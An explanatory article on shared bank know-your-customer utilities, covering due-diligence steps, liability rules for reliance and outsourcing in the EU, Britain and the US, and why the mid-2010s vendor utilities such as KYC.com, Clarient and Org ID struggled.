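# Shared bank know-your-customer utilities and why several struggled

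## What a shared know-your-customer utility does

A know-your-customer (KYC) utility is a shared body that collects customer information for several banks and, in some designs, also verifies it. KYC is the industry's term for checking who a customer is and what risk they pose. Anti-money-laundering law requires each bank separately to carry out these checks, a duty called customer due diligence (CDD), so a company with several banks goes through much the same check at each. Since about 2013, banks, software vendors and governments have built utilities to do part of this work once.

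A manufacturer with accounts at four banks might have to document the same ownership in a different way for each. Its ownership involves a holding company, a family trust and an investor abroad with 15 percent. One bank wants a diagram of the structure with a director's signature. Another has a web form with a line for each owner. A third accepts the diagram but also asks for passport copies of everyone who holds more than 10 percent. The fourth sends a spreadsheet, then sends it again eight months later because its review is due, even though the ownership hasn't changed.

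Company treasurers often complain about KYC requests. Swift's *The KYC challenges for corporate treasurers* reports on a survey by Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, and the events firm EuroFinance. In it, 93 percent of treasurers found KYC requests harder to answer than five years earlier. In Encompass' *Beyond compliance* (2025), a survey of 250 British and American treasurers, 92 percent had received requests for the same information more than once. Swift and Encompass both sell KYC products, so the figures are better evidence that the complaint is common than of how much the problem costs.

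A correspondent bank makes payments or holds accounts for another bank, often in another country, and has to check that bank as it would any customer. According to CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2015), a consultative report by a committee of central banks, the 7,000 banks that used Swift for this business had more than a million relationships with one another, and each relationship involved its own exchange of documents.

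### The steps of customer due diligence

The international standard is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering rules for governments to write into law. *Recommendation 10*, as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, lists four measures. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, divides them into nine and adds more detail. It calls any firm that must carry them out, such as a bank, an "obliged entity". Arranged in the order a firm carries them out, the measures come to six steps.

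The bank first identifies the customer, which means recording who the customer claims to be. For a company, the EU minimum is its legal form and name, registered office, main place of business if different, country of creation and the names of its legal representatives. The minimum also includes any registration and tax numbers and the names of any nominees, meaning people who hold shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf.

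The bank then verifies those claims against reliable and independent documents or data, normally before the relationship starts. Next it traces the beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control the company. It need only take "reasonable measures" to do this, but these must go far enough to satisfy it that it knows who the owners are and understands how they exercise control. An EU bank must also consult the official ownership register and report most discrepancies within 14 days. If the bank has tried everything and still finds no owner, it records that and identifies the senior managers instead.

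Next, the bank needs to understand why the customer wants the account. Where necessary, it asks about the economic rationale, the sums to expect, where the money comes from and where it goes. The bank then uses all this information to rate the risk. FATF's examples of warning signs include cash-intensive businesses, nominee shareholders, ownership more complex than the business seems to need, and links to countries with weak controls. The bank must investigate further if the rating is high and may do less if it is low.

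The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the company remains a customer. The bank compares payments with what it knows about the customer and keeps its records up to date. EU law requires an update at least every year for higher-risk customers and every five years for the rest. The bank also screens the company and its owners against sanctions lists, repeats the check whenever a name is added, and determines whether any owner is a politically exposed person (roughly, someone who holds high public office). A bank that cannot complete these steps has to turn the customer away or end the relationship.

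### Shared facts and each bank's own judgement

Some of this work yields facts that are true whichever bank asks. The rest is a view that one bank forms about one relationship.

| Step | What banks could share | What each bank settles for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Name, legal form, registration number, addresses, representatives | Whether it needs more than the legal minimum |
| Verify | Which document or register someone checked, when, and with what result | Whether that evidence is enough for this risk |
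| Trace owners | Ownership chart, owners' identities, register extracts | Whether it believes the chart is complete |
| Establish purpose | Line of business, countries of trade | Why the customer wants this account, and whether the reason makes sense |
| Rate the risk | Risk factors, possible matches with sanctions lists | The rating, and the decision to accept the customer |
| Monitor | Changes in ownership or management; in some designs, payments and alerts | Whether a payment fits the customer, and whether to report it |

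Risk ratings are hard to share because the same company can pose different risks to different banks. Suppose the manufacturer pays its domestic staff through one bank and uses another to collect payments for machines from buyers in a country with weak controls. The two banks can properly give it different ratings. EU law therefore lets a bank outsource much of the know-your-customer work but requires the bank itself to rate the customer and decide whether to accept it.

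India draws the line in another place. Under a rule of 29 December 2025, which Mondaq's *RBI Notifies Reserve Bank Of India* summarises, a bank that takes a customer's record from the central KYC register need not verify identity or address again, provided the record is current and meets the legal requirements. For every other part of CDD the bank remains responsible. (Whether a bank may lean on another regulated firm's check, which lawyers call reliance, or on a contractor's, which they call outsourcing, is a separate legal question with its own rules on blame.)

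Verification and ownership are the awkward rows in the table. Much of this information is plain fact, but how much evidence is enough depends on the risk, which each bank has to judge for itself. A bank that thinks the manufacturer's trust may be a front will not accept the extract that satisfied another bank. For this reason the CPMI's central bankers described a utility's file as a "starting point" and expected banks to go on collecting more information from customers directly. The savings depend heavily on how much of the check each bank still does itself after the utility has supplied the file.

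Regulators can reduce the repeated work that arises only because banks ask for the same information in different formats. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is drafting standards on exactly which information banks must collect. Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS* reported that AMLA planned to send a revised draft to the European Commission in the third quarter of 2026. Common fields would spare the manufacturer some of its four formats, but the banks would still differ in how much risk they accept.

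### Three designs

"KYC utility" is a commercial label without a clear definition, as noted in *KYC Utilities and Beyond* by CGAP, a partnership that works on access to finance for poor people. Organizations called KYC utilities do quite different things, and the most useful way to distinguish them is by what they provide to the bank.

The simplest kind of utility is a document store. The customer uploads its documents or fills in one standard template, and each bank with permission downloads them. The operator may check that nothing is missing, but it does not confirm that the contents are accurate. A manufacturer that uses four banks, for example, sends its ownership chart once, but all four banks still have to verify it.

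With a verified file, the operator does some of that checking, but how much varies a lot. According to the public descriptions that the CPMI collected from five utilities in 2015, Bankers Almanac had a content team review the data before publication, while Clarient tied each entry to a supporting document and sent inconsistencies back to the customer. Thomson Reuters' Accelus Org ID also added public data and a risk score. "Validated" can mean any of these, so a bank that wants to use such a file needs to know what the operator did.

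A more recent variant shares the result of a check without the underlying documents. Crosman's *Solo pilots bank-fintech data sharing while Treasury watches* (2026) reports that a US company called Solo is piloting a network through which banks and financial technology firms share the results of KYC checks. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network is observing the trial. The aim is to find out whether other institutions can reuse completed checks when a customer opens an account, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Target Repeat Checks That Drive Customers Away* (2026). A result alone is quick to use but harder to question than a file that includes the customer's passport.

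In the remaining design, members pool what they have seen a customer do, and the utility returns a joint assessment or an alert. It might report that payments through three banks form a pattern, or that a name is on another member's list of bad actors. Solo's network also carries such lists, so one system can combine two designs. EU law allows partnerships of banks to exchange even suspicions and risk analyses, but broadly only about customers who show signs of higher risk, or when a bank needs more information to tell whether a customer is higher risk. A member must not rely solely on what it receives, and must assess an alert itself before dropping a customer because of it.

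McKinsey's *A KYC–AML utility* sorts utilities differently, into data repositories, utilities that analyse transactions, and fully outsourced ones whose staff investigate customers for the members. These categories are a reasonable way to plan a project because they follow the work the utility does. But the repository in this scheme holds blacklists and reports of suspicious activity alongside ownership records. These are very different things to share, because customers supply their ownership records and know they are there, while suspicions come from banks and must be kept secret from the customer.

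### Who pays, who sees the file and who updates it

In the commercial model, the utility charges banks but not the companies whose files it holds. CGAP's *Collaborative Customer Due Diligence* describes Thomson Reuters as charging banks and other financial firms for access to its central database of corporate clients, and two Thomson Reuters employees told corporate treasurers in Treasury Today that the utilities were free for them. Not charging companies makes sense because they have to be persuaded to supply the files that the utility sells. CGAP notes that fees may shut out smaller financial firms. Besides the subscription, a bank must pay to connect its own systems, a cost that weighed heavily in Singapore's project.

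Companies might pay instead. The Centre for Finance, Innovation and Technology (CFIT), a British industry body, has tested a reusable digital identity for companies. Roughly 80 percent of the businesses it surveyed said they would pay to use one, according to Biometric Update's *Digital company ID could save UK financial sector £1.7B*. Their answers don't commit them to paying, and CFIT's chief executive still called who pays "the big question".

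An institution normally needs the customer's permission to see the information in a utility. In the utilities that the CPMI examined, the party that supplied the information decided which banks could see it. The Paypers' *India rolls out Central KYC 2.0 for banks and insurers* describes a similar rule for individuals in the new version of India's central register, where customers use a one-time password to consent before an institution retrieves their record. Even with permission, some countries' privacy laws may forbid a utility to store or share certain details, especially across borders.

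A utility that shares alerts cannot rely on customers' consent. FATF's rules forbid a bank to disclose that it is reporting a suspicion, and asking a customer for permission to share suspicions about them would reveal those suspicions. The utility therefore needs a law that allows sharing without consent, which is much harder to obtain than consent itself.

The customer does most of the work of keeping the file current. When the manufacturer's foreign investor sells out, the company has to upload a new chart, and the operator has to decide in advance which events require an update. Some operators also schedule regular updates. Markit and Genpact, for example, advertised an annual refresh for the service they ran. The bank with the strictest requirements determines how often the file must be updated. If one of the four banks rates the manufacturer as higher risk, EU law will require that bank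 to renew its information every year, while the other three could wait up to five years.

The CPMI found that correspondent banks in some countries were reluctant to use know-your-customer utilities because they doubted that the information was always up to date or correct. India addresses this by attaching to each record a confidence score and a mark showing whether a financial institution has verified the data. This reflects the reliability of each record more accurately than a uniform approval would, but the bank still has to decide what score is good enough.

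### The promised gains

The Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) made the case for a utility in a short FAQ to *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*, the after-action report on its own attempt at one. It argued that when each bank does KYC alone, banks duplicate effort, customers with several accounts have to provide the same information several times, and criminals can exploit the fact that one bank may not know what another does. A utility is meant to reduce all three problems.

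Estimates of how much a utility saves by reducing duplicate work are uncertain. Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022) cites a calculation by the consultancy Capgemini that a utility can save firms up to half of their data-collection costs, but calls such computations "tenuous". Even if the figure is right, it excludes the costs of rating customers, deciding whether to accept them and monitoring them. CFIT forecasts that its digital identity could save British financial institutions £1.7 billion, but it also promotes the scheme. The CPMI's central bankers also expected lower costs, faster checks and more consistent data, but they relied mainly on interviews and said they had no broad quantitative analysis.

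The benefit to customers is easier to believe in, since even a plain document store would let the manufacturer upload its chart once. But the benefit depends on how many of its banks join. If only three of the four do, the manufacturer has to fill in both the shared template and the fourth bank's spreadsheet, and may be worse off for a while. However many join, all four will still ask about the purpose of each account.

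The public benefits most from closing the gaps between banks, but the first two designs do the least to close them. Suppose one of the manufacturer's banks suspects that the company's invoices are false and closes its account. When the company applies to another bank, that bank receives a complete, verified file with every owner's passport in order and nothing about the invoices. A common file does prevent the cruder trick of showing different ownership charts to different banks. Catching the false invoices requires an alert or a joint review of the payments, both of which are subject to legal conditions.

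No one knows whether pooling would then reduce money laundering. CGAP observes that each provider now judges the customer separately, on limited facts, and that laundering shows no sign of having subsided despite heavy spending since 1990. This is a fair criticism of separate checks but a weaker argument for shared ones, and CGAP itself says the effect of the new technologies on financial crime still needs research.

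## Who is liable when another party did the check

Anti-money-laundering law generally allows a bank to use a check that someone else has carried out, but the bank usually stays liable if that check was poor. Every shared utility has had to work within this rule. A bank can therefore pay for a verified file, use it in good faith and still face a penalty for the utility's mistake.

### Reliance and outsourcing

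Under FATF's Recommendation 17, governments may let banks rely on another firm's customer due diligence, but don't have to. Where this is allowed, a bank can use the other firm's work for three parts of the process: establishing the customer's identity, tracing the owners and understanding the purpose of the relationship. The bank must still do the monitoring itself.

*FATF 40 Recommendations*, a summary by the vendor The Art of Service, gives the main conditions for relying on another firm's customer checks. The bank must obtain the information immediately and take adequate steps to satisfy itself that the other firm will produce its records on request. The other firm must be supervised and have its own procedures for customer checks and record-keeping. Even when these conditions are met, the bank remains ultimately responsible.

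So a bank that relies on another bank's check does less work but is still liable if that check wasn't done properly. If Bank B accepts Bank A's check of the manufacturer's directors, the supervisor won't object that B never saw the passports itself. But if A never looked at them either, B has failed in its own duty.

According to the interpretive note in CFATF's *Recommendation 17*, the recommendation does not cover outsourcing or agency, and the firm on which a bank relies will usually have its own relationship with the customer. Bank A checked the manufacturer because the manufacturer wanted an account there, whereas a contractor does the check because Bank B hired it, and follows B's procedures.

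A software company that runs a utility, storing and verifying files, is not normally an obliged entity. It has no account to offer the manufacturer and no CDD duty of its own, so a bank generally can't rely on it in the legal sense, however thorough its work. The bank can instead treat the operator as a contractor, whose checks then count as the bank's own. Or it can treat the utility as a data source, like a commercial database, and do the verification itself using the file as evidence.

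Banks can partly avoid the problem by relying on one another. If the utility only passes Bank A's completed check to Bank B, B relies on A rather than on the utility. But A must be willing to give its documents to a competitor on request, and in most countries B is still responsible for the result.

### The rules in the EU, Britain and the United States

The European Union's new regulation, 2024/1624, lets a firm rely only on checks by other obliged entities, which must work under equivalent rules and supervision. Articles 48 and 49 cover the same three parts of customer due diligence as FATF's standard, so they do not cover screening for sanctions or for politically exposed persons. The two firms need a written agreement, and the one that did the check must supply its evidence within five working days. The firm that relies on the check remains ultimately responsible.

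Article 18 governs outsourcing, which is the likelier route for a utility. The bank must notify its supervisor before the work starts, and it is fully liable for anything the contractor does or fails to do. Besides rating customers and deciding whom to accept, it must keep four other tasks for itself. It has to draw up and approve the assessment of risks across its whole business, approve its internal policies, approve the criteria for spotting suspicious transactions, and report suspicions to the authorities. (Another obliged entity in the same group and country may do the reporting.)

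Under Article 18, a contractor must apply the policies and procedures of the bank that hired it, and the bank must check regularly that it does. The operator of a shared service with ten member banks could therefore face ten sets of policies and ten sets of inspections. It can check a customer once, to one standard, only if all ten banks adopt a common policy. Article 18 does not forbid this, but each bank must still be able to explain to its supervisor why the operator works as it does and how its work addresses the bank's own risks.

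AMLA has until 10 July 2027 to issue guidelines on reliance and outsourcing. The regulation starts to apply on the same day, so banks may have to finalize their contracts before they know how supervisors will interpret these articles.

In Britain, regulation 39 of *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2017), usually known as the Money Laundering Regulations, lets a firm rely on another regulated firm to check a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. The relying firm "remains liable for any failure" to apply these measures. It must obtain the information at once and arrange to receive copies of the documents immediately on request. *Reliance arrangements*, a page in the handbook for officials who inspect businesses, also states that the relying business remains liable for any breach.

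Regulation 39 allows reliance on organisations whose members are regulated firms, as well as on individual firms. A utility company whose shareholders are all banks could argue that it qualifies, because shareholders count as members in British company law. The EU's Article 48 contains no such wording. Even if the argument succeeded, it would help little, because a bank that relied on the utility would still be liable.

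Other utilities would be contractors. Regulation 39 permits outsourcing only if the bank remains liable. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) writes guidance for the British financial industry. It states more broadly that a firm regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) cannot contract out of its regulatory responsibilities, whether the contractor is in Britain or abroad (JMLSG, 2025).

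American law is more permissive, but only between regulated institutions. Under 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6), in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank may rely on another financial institution's identification of a customer who has, or is opening, an account or similar relationship with that institution. The reliance must be reasonable under the circumstances. The other institution must have a federal regulator and be required to have an anti-money-laundering program. It must also contract to certify annually that it has implemented that program and will carry out the bank's identification procedures.

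When the US Treasury and the bank regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they explained that a bank that can show it met the conditions "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure, while a bank that missed any of them remains solely responsible. The promise of protection appears only in that explanation, not in the rule itself. Some commenters on the draft had asked for a way to avoid duplicate checks, and promoters of utilities made the same argument a decade later. The promise is in tension with Recommendation 17, under which the bank that relies on another party remains responsible.

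This promise does not cover a utility run by a software company. The Treasury distinguished reliance from the use of an agent, and a bank is ultimately responsible for its agent's compliance. American regulators have some power over contractors, though, because federal agencies can examine the services that contractors perform for the banks those agencies regulate.

| | European Union | Britain | United States |
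|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Regulation 2024/1624, Articles 18 and 48–50 | Money Laundering Regulations 2017, regulation 39 | 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6) |
| On whom a bank may rely | Another obliged entity | Another regulated firm, or an organisation of such firms | A financial institution with a federal regulator |
| What reliance covers | Identity, owners, purpose | Identity, owners, purpose | The bank's customer-identification procedures |
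| Paperwork | Written agreement; evidence within five working days | Information at once; copies immediately on request | Contract and yearly certification |
| Who answers if that firm's check was poor | The bank that relied | The bank that relied | The firm that did the check, if the bank met every condition |
| Who answers if a contractor's check was poor | The bank | The bank | The bank |

### A file that names the wrong owner

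Suppose a utility verifies the manufacturer's ownership once for all its members. A holding company owns 85 percent of the manufacturer. The file lists Ms Keller as the owner of 40 percent of the holding company and the family trust as the owner of the rest, but Keller sold her stake two months ago to Mr Moreau, who has a conviction for fraud. His indirect stake in the manufacturer is 34 percent (40 percent of 85), above the 25 percent at which EU law normally treats a shareholder as a beneficial owner. The operator missed the sale because it checked the ownership chart against an old list of shareholders. Banks A and B download the file and open accounts, and Moreau starts moving stolen money through both.

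A wrong name doesn't by itself put a bank in breach, because the bank only has to take reasonable measures. In the European Union, it must be able to show its supervisor that those measures suited the risk, and its contractor may consult the official ownership register on its behalf. If the register already named Moreau and nobody checked it, both banks have a weak defence. If it still named Keller and nothing else about the company seemed odd, their defence is much stronger.

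If the check was inadequate, an EU supervisor can penalise banks A and B separately, because the operator's carelessness counts as theirs. The operator has no customer due diligence duty, so it faces no penalty for breaching one. The result is the same in Britain, and an American bank would also be responsible for its contractor's work.

If Bank B relied directly on Bank A and A made the mistake, B is still liable in the EU and Britain, and A is also liable for its own account. An American Bank B with the right contract and certificate could invoke the Treasury's promise, but the promise may not cover this mistake. It concerns the identity of the customer, which here is the company, and the rule leaves the bank's other duties intact. Beneficial owners come under a separate section, 1010.230, which the eCFR cites for the definition. That section had a similar reliance clause when the Treasury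 issued it in 2016, but a bank would be unwise to assume that a 2003 promise about identifying customers also covers a wrongly named owner.

Either bank can try to recover its losses from the operator, but the amount depends on the contract. Suppose Bank A pays the utility €50,000 a year and the contract caps the operator's liability at one year's fees. The mistake costs Bank A €2 million in fines and €500,000 to review its other files. It recovers at most €50,000, or 2 percent of its loss. A higher cap would help only if the operator had the money to pay several banks at once, since the same wrong chart went to all of them. Some courts may also refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse a regulator's fine, on the ground that reimbursement defeats the fine's purpose.

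A bank might repeat the check because skipping it can cost more. Using the same invented figures, suppose a second look at ownership costs €200 per customer and would catch a €2.5 million error in one file in 5,000. Skipping it would cost the bank an average of €500 per customer, so repeating the check is cheaper, even though the bank has already paid the utility to do it. In practice, a bank would probably repeat the work only for riskier customers, but companies with layers of owners are riskier and their files also take the most work.

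### The Payments Strategy Forum

In 2017 British banks and payment firms tried to design a system for sharing KYC data and had to decide who would bear this loss. They worked through the Payments Strategy Forum, which the country's payments regulator had set up. The Forum's "Liability Model" workstream dealt with a different problem.

The Payments Strategy Forum's April update, *Financial Crime, Security and Data Working Group* (2017), lists KYC sharing and liability as separate projects. The liability project dealt with indirect access, in which a small payment company reaches the payment system through a larger provider. The larger provider may fear being blamed for the small company's customers. The project planned to survey both sides about gaps in the JMLSG guidance. In *Who carries the can?* (2017), a white paper written in association with the Forum, the Emerging Payments Association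 argued that it is too often unclear who is to blame for a breach in payments technology, especially with so many business models.

The Payments Strategy Forum's *Trusted KYC Data Sharing* (2017) proposed common standards for banks to pass a small business's core data to another provider, with the customer's consent. The bank that sent the data would not be liable for it, and each provider that received it would still carry out its own due diligence. The Forum chose small businesses because existing services did not cater for them and because answering KYC requests cost them a lot relative to the services they bought.

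Freeing the sender from liability was probably necessary to get large banks to take part. They held most of the data, few rules obliged them to share it, and the benefit went mainly to the firms that received it. Liability for a competitor's new customer would have given them a good reason to stay out. But a recipient with no claim on the sender has to protect itself another way, most obviously by checking the data again.

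Respondents to the Forum's consultation asked for a clear liability model. The Forum agreed and scheduled one for the first half of 2018, but limited it to data corrupted or altered during the exchange without the customer's permission. It did not cover decisions that a provider made based on another party's verification. In the Keller case, the model would not have covered Banks A and B, because the file arrived unchanged.

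According to the Payments Strategy Forum's companion implementation plan, some respondents suggested that the governing body's liability model should also cover losses from errors that occur even though everyone has followed the standards. That would have covered the Keller case. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with the narrow model in the same plan, and the Forum left the details to whoever took over the project.

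Ruth Evans, who chaired the Payments Strategy Forum, wrote to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, on 13 November 2017, offering it two separate proposals, one on KYC sharing and one on indirect access. Stephen Jones, UK Finance's chief executive, later announced that it had accepted both. For indirect access, Evans's letter proposed asking the FCA to find examples of poor risk assessments that were influenced too much by worries about liability. The Forum evidently thought that fear of blame could make firms judge customers badly, and supporters of a safe harbour make much the same point.

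### Should a bank have a safe harbour?

A safe harbour would protect a bank from penalties for mistakes in a shared file if the bank had met certain conditions. The main argument against one is that liability gives the bank a reason to do its own check. In the example, €2 million of the €2.5 million loss was a fine. Without the fine, skipping the second check would cost the bank €100 per customer on average, less than the €200 the check costs. The bank would sensibly stop checking, even though Moreau would be as dangerous as before.

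Sharing makes this more serious because every bank that accepts the operator's file without question also accepts its mistakes. If each of the manufacturer's banks checked ownership for itself, one of them might learn of the sale and close the account or report its suspicion. A bank also sees things that the operator doesn't, such as regular payments to a Mr Moreau who appears nowhere in the ownership chart, and it should have every reason to follow these up.

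Supporters of a safe harbour can answer that much repeated checking is useless. If Bank B asks the manufacturer for the same outdated shareholder list that misled the operator, it will spend another €200 to make the same mistake. B can do better only by using a different source or asking a different question. Liability encourages it to do that, but also to collect duplicate paperwork that will look good to a supervisor later. Fear of a penalty may also lead the bank to turn away an honest company with complicated ownership, because refusing it costs less than investigating it.

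Under the American rule, a bank gets relief only if its reliance was reasonable. This suggests how a safe harbour might preserve some of the incentive to look for warning signs. If Bank B had noticed the payments to Moreau and ignored them, it would struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable. But a supervisor applies this test after something has gone wrong, when the warning signs are easier to see, so a cautious bank might keep repeating checks to be sure of meeting it.

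The American relief also depends on another supervised institution being answerable for the check, and with a typical utility there isn't one. If the law excused Banks A and B and placed no duty on the operator, no one would face a penalty for missing Moreau, and the operator's only reasons to be careful would be its contracts and reputation. Legislators who want a safe harbour for utilities should therefore first license and supervise the operators, and give them duties that a regulator can enforce. That would raise the operators' costs, and so their fees.

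A narrower safe harbour is easier to defend. It could cover facts with a definite source, such as a company's registration number or the authenticity of a director's passport, where a second check rarely adds anything. India already has roughly this rule for records from its central register. Each bank would still have to decide whether the ownership chart was complete. Banks would save the most work on companies with one or two obvious owners, and much less on the manufacturer, with its holding company and trust.

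## The competing vendor utilities of the mid-2010s

A software vendor could not take over a bank's liability under these rules, but it could take over much of the paperwork. Three commercial utilities opened on that basis within about fifteen months: Thomson Reuters' Org ID in March 2014, KYC.com in May 2014 and Clarient Entity Hub in June 2015. (Swift was developing a registry at the same time, but for files on banks.)

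All three wanted investment banks as members. These banks trade with asset managers, some of which run thousands of funds, and each fund may be a separate legal entity with its own file. Because the same funds deal with several banks, their files looked well suited to sharing. Ray's *Emergence of a Utility Model*, a report from the research firm Celent, cited possible savings of 30 to 50 percent of KYC operating costs but called the evidence anecdotal.

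### KYC.com

KYC.com was a joint venture of Markit, which sold financial data, and Genpact, which ran back-office work for large companies. Citi, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Morgan Stanley helped design it. It opened on 22 May 2014 on the usual terms, with banks paying a subscription and their customers paying nothing. Genpact (2014) offered banks storage as well as staff, in seven cities from Dallas to Bangalore, who would collect documents, monitor customers for changes and revalidate files on a schedule.

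By November 2014, more than 600 asset managers and companies had registered, according to Genpact. Genpact's *Six G14 Dealers Implementing Markit* (2015) put the number at 1,000 in March 2015, with more than 20,000 funds and other entities between them. The six dealers in the title are the four design banks, BNP Paribas and UBS, all members of the G14 group of large derivatives dealers. Later in the document, Genpact described the six as "actively looking to implement" the service, a weaker claim than the title's.

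The venture claimed over 2,100 registered firms and "a market share of 72% of the G14 dealers" in a later company statement, carried in Finextra's *Dow Jones, Exiger, Regulatory DataCorp and team up*. It did not explain whether the 72% meant about ten of the fourteen dealers or dealers with 72% of the group's business. The number of registered firms also does not show how many customers had uploaded a complete file.

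### Clarient Entity Hub

Clarient belonged to its users. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes securities trades after they are agreed, signed a memorandum with Barclays, Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase in September 2013. BNY Mellon and State Street joined later, according to A-Team Insight's *DTCC Pushes Forward with Clarient Client Reference Data Utility*. DTCC (2014) announced the new company on 29 July 2014 and described it as the world's only "user owned and governed" utility for client data and documents.

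DTCC planned to open Clarient in 2014, but it became available only in June 2015. Its founders were also its first users. In a statement published by DerivSource, Clarient said that over 90 clients had signed up and that it held more than 2 million validated legal entities.

Clarient's 2 million is not comparable with KYC.com's 20,000. DTCC already owned Avox, a database of basic facts about companies, such as their addresses and corporate parents. Avox covered over 1.5 million entities before Clarient opened, and probably supplied most of the 2 million. In October 2015 Clarient added a service that assembled KYC records from public sources, and it expected to have just over 50,000 of those records by the end of March 2016.

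### Org ID, the merger and the closure

Thomson Reuters had an industry working group but no founding banks. It launched Org ID on 19 March 2014, promising a globally recognised KYC "passport" (Thomson Reuters, 2014). The first live user was the company's own currency-brokerage subsidiary.

When a bank wanted to take on a client, it placed an order with Thomson Reuters, whose staff contacted the client, collected the data and uploaded it, according to WatersTechnology's *Thomson Reuters Launches KYC Managed Service*. Other firms could then see the file if they had authorisation. The institutions, which included asset managers as well as banks, paid for the service. Man Group, a large hedge-fund manager, signed up in January 2015, when Thomson Reuters (2015) reported that the service held over 12,000 records.

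Two years later Thomson Reuters (2017) reported 23 financial institutions, over 200,000 records "published to date" and more than 2,000 clients taken on or refreshed each month. The last two figures don't quite match. At 2,000 a month, the service would have handled about 72,000 clients in its three years, so either a "record" covered less than a whole client, perhaps a single fund, or Thomson Reuters counted refreshed files again.

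By then Clarient's owners wanted to sell. A Thomson Reuters manager told WatersTechnology that DTCC and the founding banks had approached his company. A-Team Insight's *Big News at Thomson Reuters with Acquisitions of Avox and Clarient* reported a rumour that DTCC no longer wanted to fund the business. The parties signed the deal on 6 February 2017, and Thomson Reuters completed the purchase on 20 March without disclosing the price. It is unclear whether BNY Mellon was an owner. Thomson Reuters named it as one in February, but the sellers' lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb, left it out of *Consortium Sells Know Your Customer Managed Services Solution* (2017).

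Thomson Reuters combined Clarient with Org ID under the name KYC as a Service. The business became part of Refinitiv, the new name for Thomson Reuters' financial and risk division, which decided in June 2019 to close it. A-Team Insight's *Refinitiv Withdraws KYC as a Service Solution* reports that the decision followed a review by consultants and that the service was thought to be suffering from weak take-up and high overheads. About a month earlier, Bloomberg had decided to withdraw a competing product, Entity Exchange.

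Refinitiv's own explanation was vaguer. Phil Cotter, who ran its risk business, told A-Team Insight that customers needed to move to newer products. He also mentioned a paper on Singapore's attempt, which had shown how hard a utility is to set up.

### How the rivals divided the customers

Fenergo, a software company, blames the failure of this first generation on the division of banks among different utilities. In its blog post *KYC Utilities: The Second Coming*, it argues that because each utility had different members, few customers had several banks on the same one, so banks had little chance to reuse a customer's file. Fenergo sells competing software and used this argument to recommend another design, but the membership lists support the argument. KYC.com named six dealers in March 2015 and Clarient had six founder banks, with no bank on both lists.

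Suppose the manufacturer uses HSBC, Citi, Barclays and a smaller bank. HSBC and Citi can share a file through KYC.com, but Barclays uses Clarient and the smaller bank uses Org ID. Assume also that each file costs €300 to prepare (an invented figure) and that banks on the same utility split the cost equally.

| Arrangement | Files the manufacturer supplies | Pairs of banks that share a file, out of six | Cost to each bank |
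|---|---|---|---|
| No utility | 4 | 0 | €300 |
| One utility for all four banks | 1 | 6 | €75 |
| Three utilities | 3 | 1 | €150 for HSBC and Citi, €300 for the other two |
| Two utilities, after Clarient and Org ID merge | 2 | 2 | €150 |

With three utilities, the manufacturer has to provide three files instead of four, whereas a single utility would have required only one. Barclays and the smaller bank save nothing from sharing, so they gain only if the utility's staff work more cheaply or more carefully than their own.

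In January 2015, before any of the three utilities had closed, Celent's *Issues with Multiple Utility Services in KYC* (Ray, 2015) described Org ID, KYC.com and Clarient as very similar in coverage and said they recreated some of the duplication they were meant to remove. Celent was not selling a utility, so this is good independent support for the claim that the split between them was wasteful. It cannot show that the split caused the closures, since those came later.

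A bank could have avoided the split by joining more than one utility. Several also joined Swift's registry, and Swift (2014) listed Barclays, Citi, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and J.P. Morgan among its participants. But they joined it to exchange information about banks, which would not have helped the manufacturer. For ordinary customers, a second subscription meant another fee and possibly conflicting information. Reetu Khosla of the software company Pegasystems, quoted in Euromoney's *KYC registries becoming useful data utilities*, said banks did not want several utilities with conflicting information. If one file named Ms Keller as an owner and another named Mr Moreau, the discrepancy would be a useful warning, but the bank would have to investigate it itself.

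The utilities could also have exchanged files with one another, but Brinda Murty of Genpact said in FOW's *Maximising utility* that they "simply do not hold enough data to make this viable". Her remark suggests that, besides the files being split among the utilities, each utility had too few to offer the others much. She still expected customers to force the utilities to connect eventually. In *KYC utilities and future of regulatory onboarding*, an outside contributor to Finextra counted 15 competing utilities and thought the industry could support three or four.

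### Whether a single utility would have done better

The 2017 merger is a rough test of whether the split between utilities was the only serious problem. It put Clarient's remaining banks and Org ID's customers under one owner, which in the example doubles the number of pairs of banks that can share a file. If the split had been the only serious problem, the larger service would probably have done better, but its owner gave up two years later. The test is imperfect because KYC.com was still in business and Bloomberg had entered the market in 2016.

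Differences between banks' requirements would have limited even a utility with no competitors. PJ Di Giammarino of JWG, a think-tank on financial regulation, pointed out in Euromoney's *Banks join forces to confront due-diligence challenge* that no detailed standard set out what banks needed to know about their customers or how to check it, so every bank had written its own procedures. In the same article, Enrico Camerinelli, an analyst at Aite Group, argued that the lack of uniform rules gave several providers room to compete.

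Document rules also varied by country. Some banks in Singapore and Hong Kong wanted certified copies, according to Euromoney's *KYC utilities embrace standardization*. KYC.com collected copies certified by a notary or a legal department, and its staff attested to their source. Jon May, its chief executive, considered the problem manageable. He also thought the market was unlikely to consolidate because the utilities differed, although the only difference he gave was Swift's niche.

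The companies announced how many registrations, records and members they had, but not how many files more than one bank used. That number would help show how much the banks shared, since the other counts can grow even when banks share almost nothing. For example, Org ID could add thousands of records by doing separate work for each of its 23 institutions.

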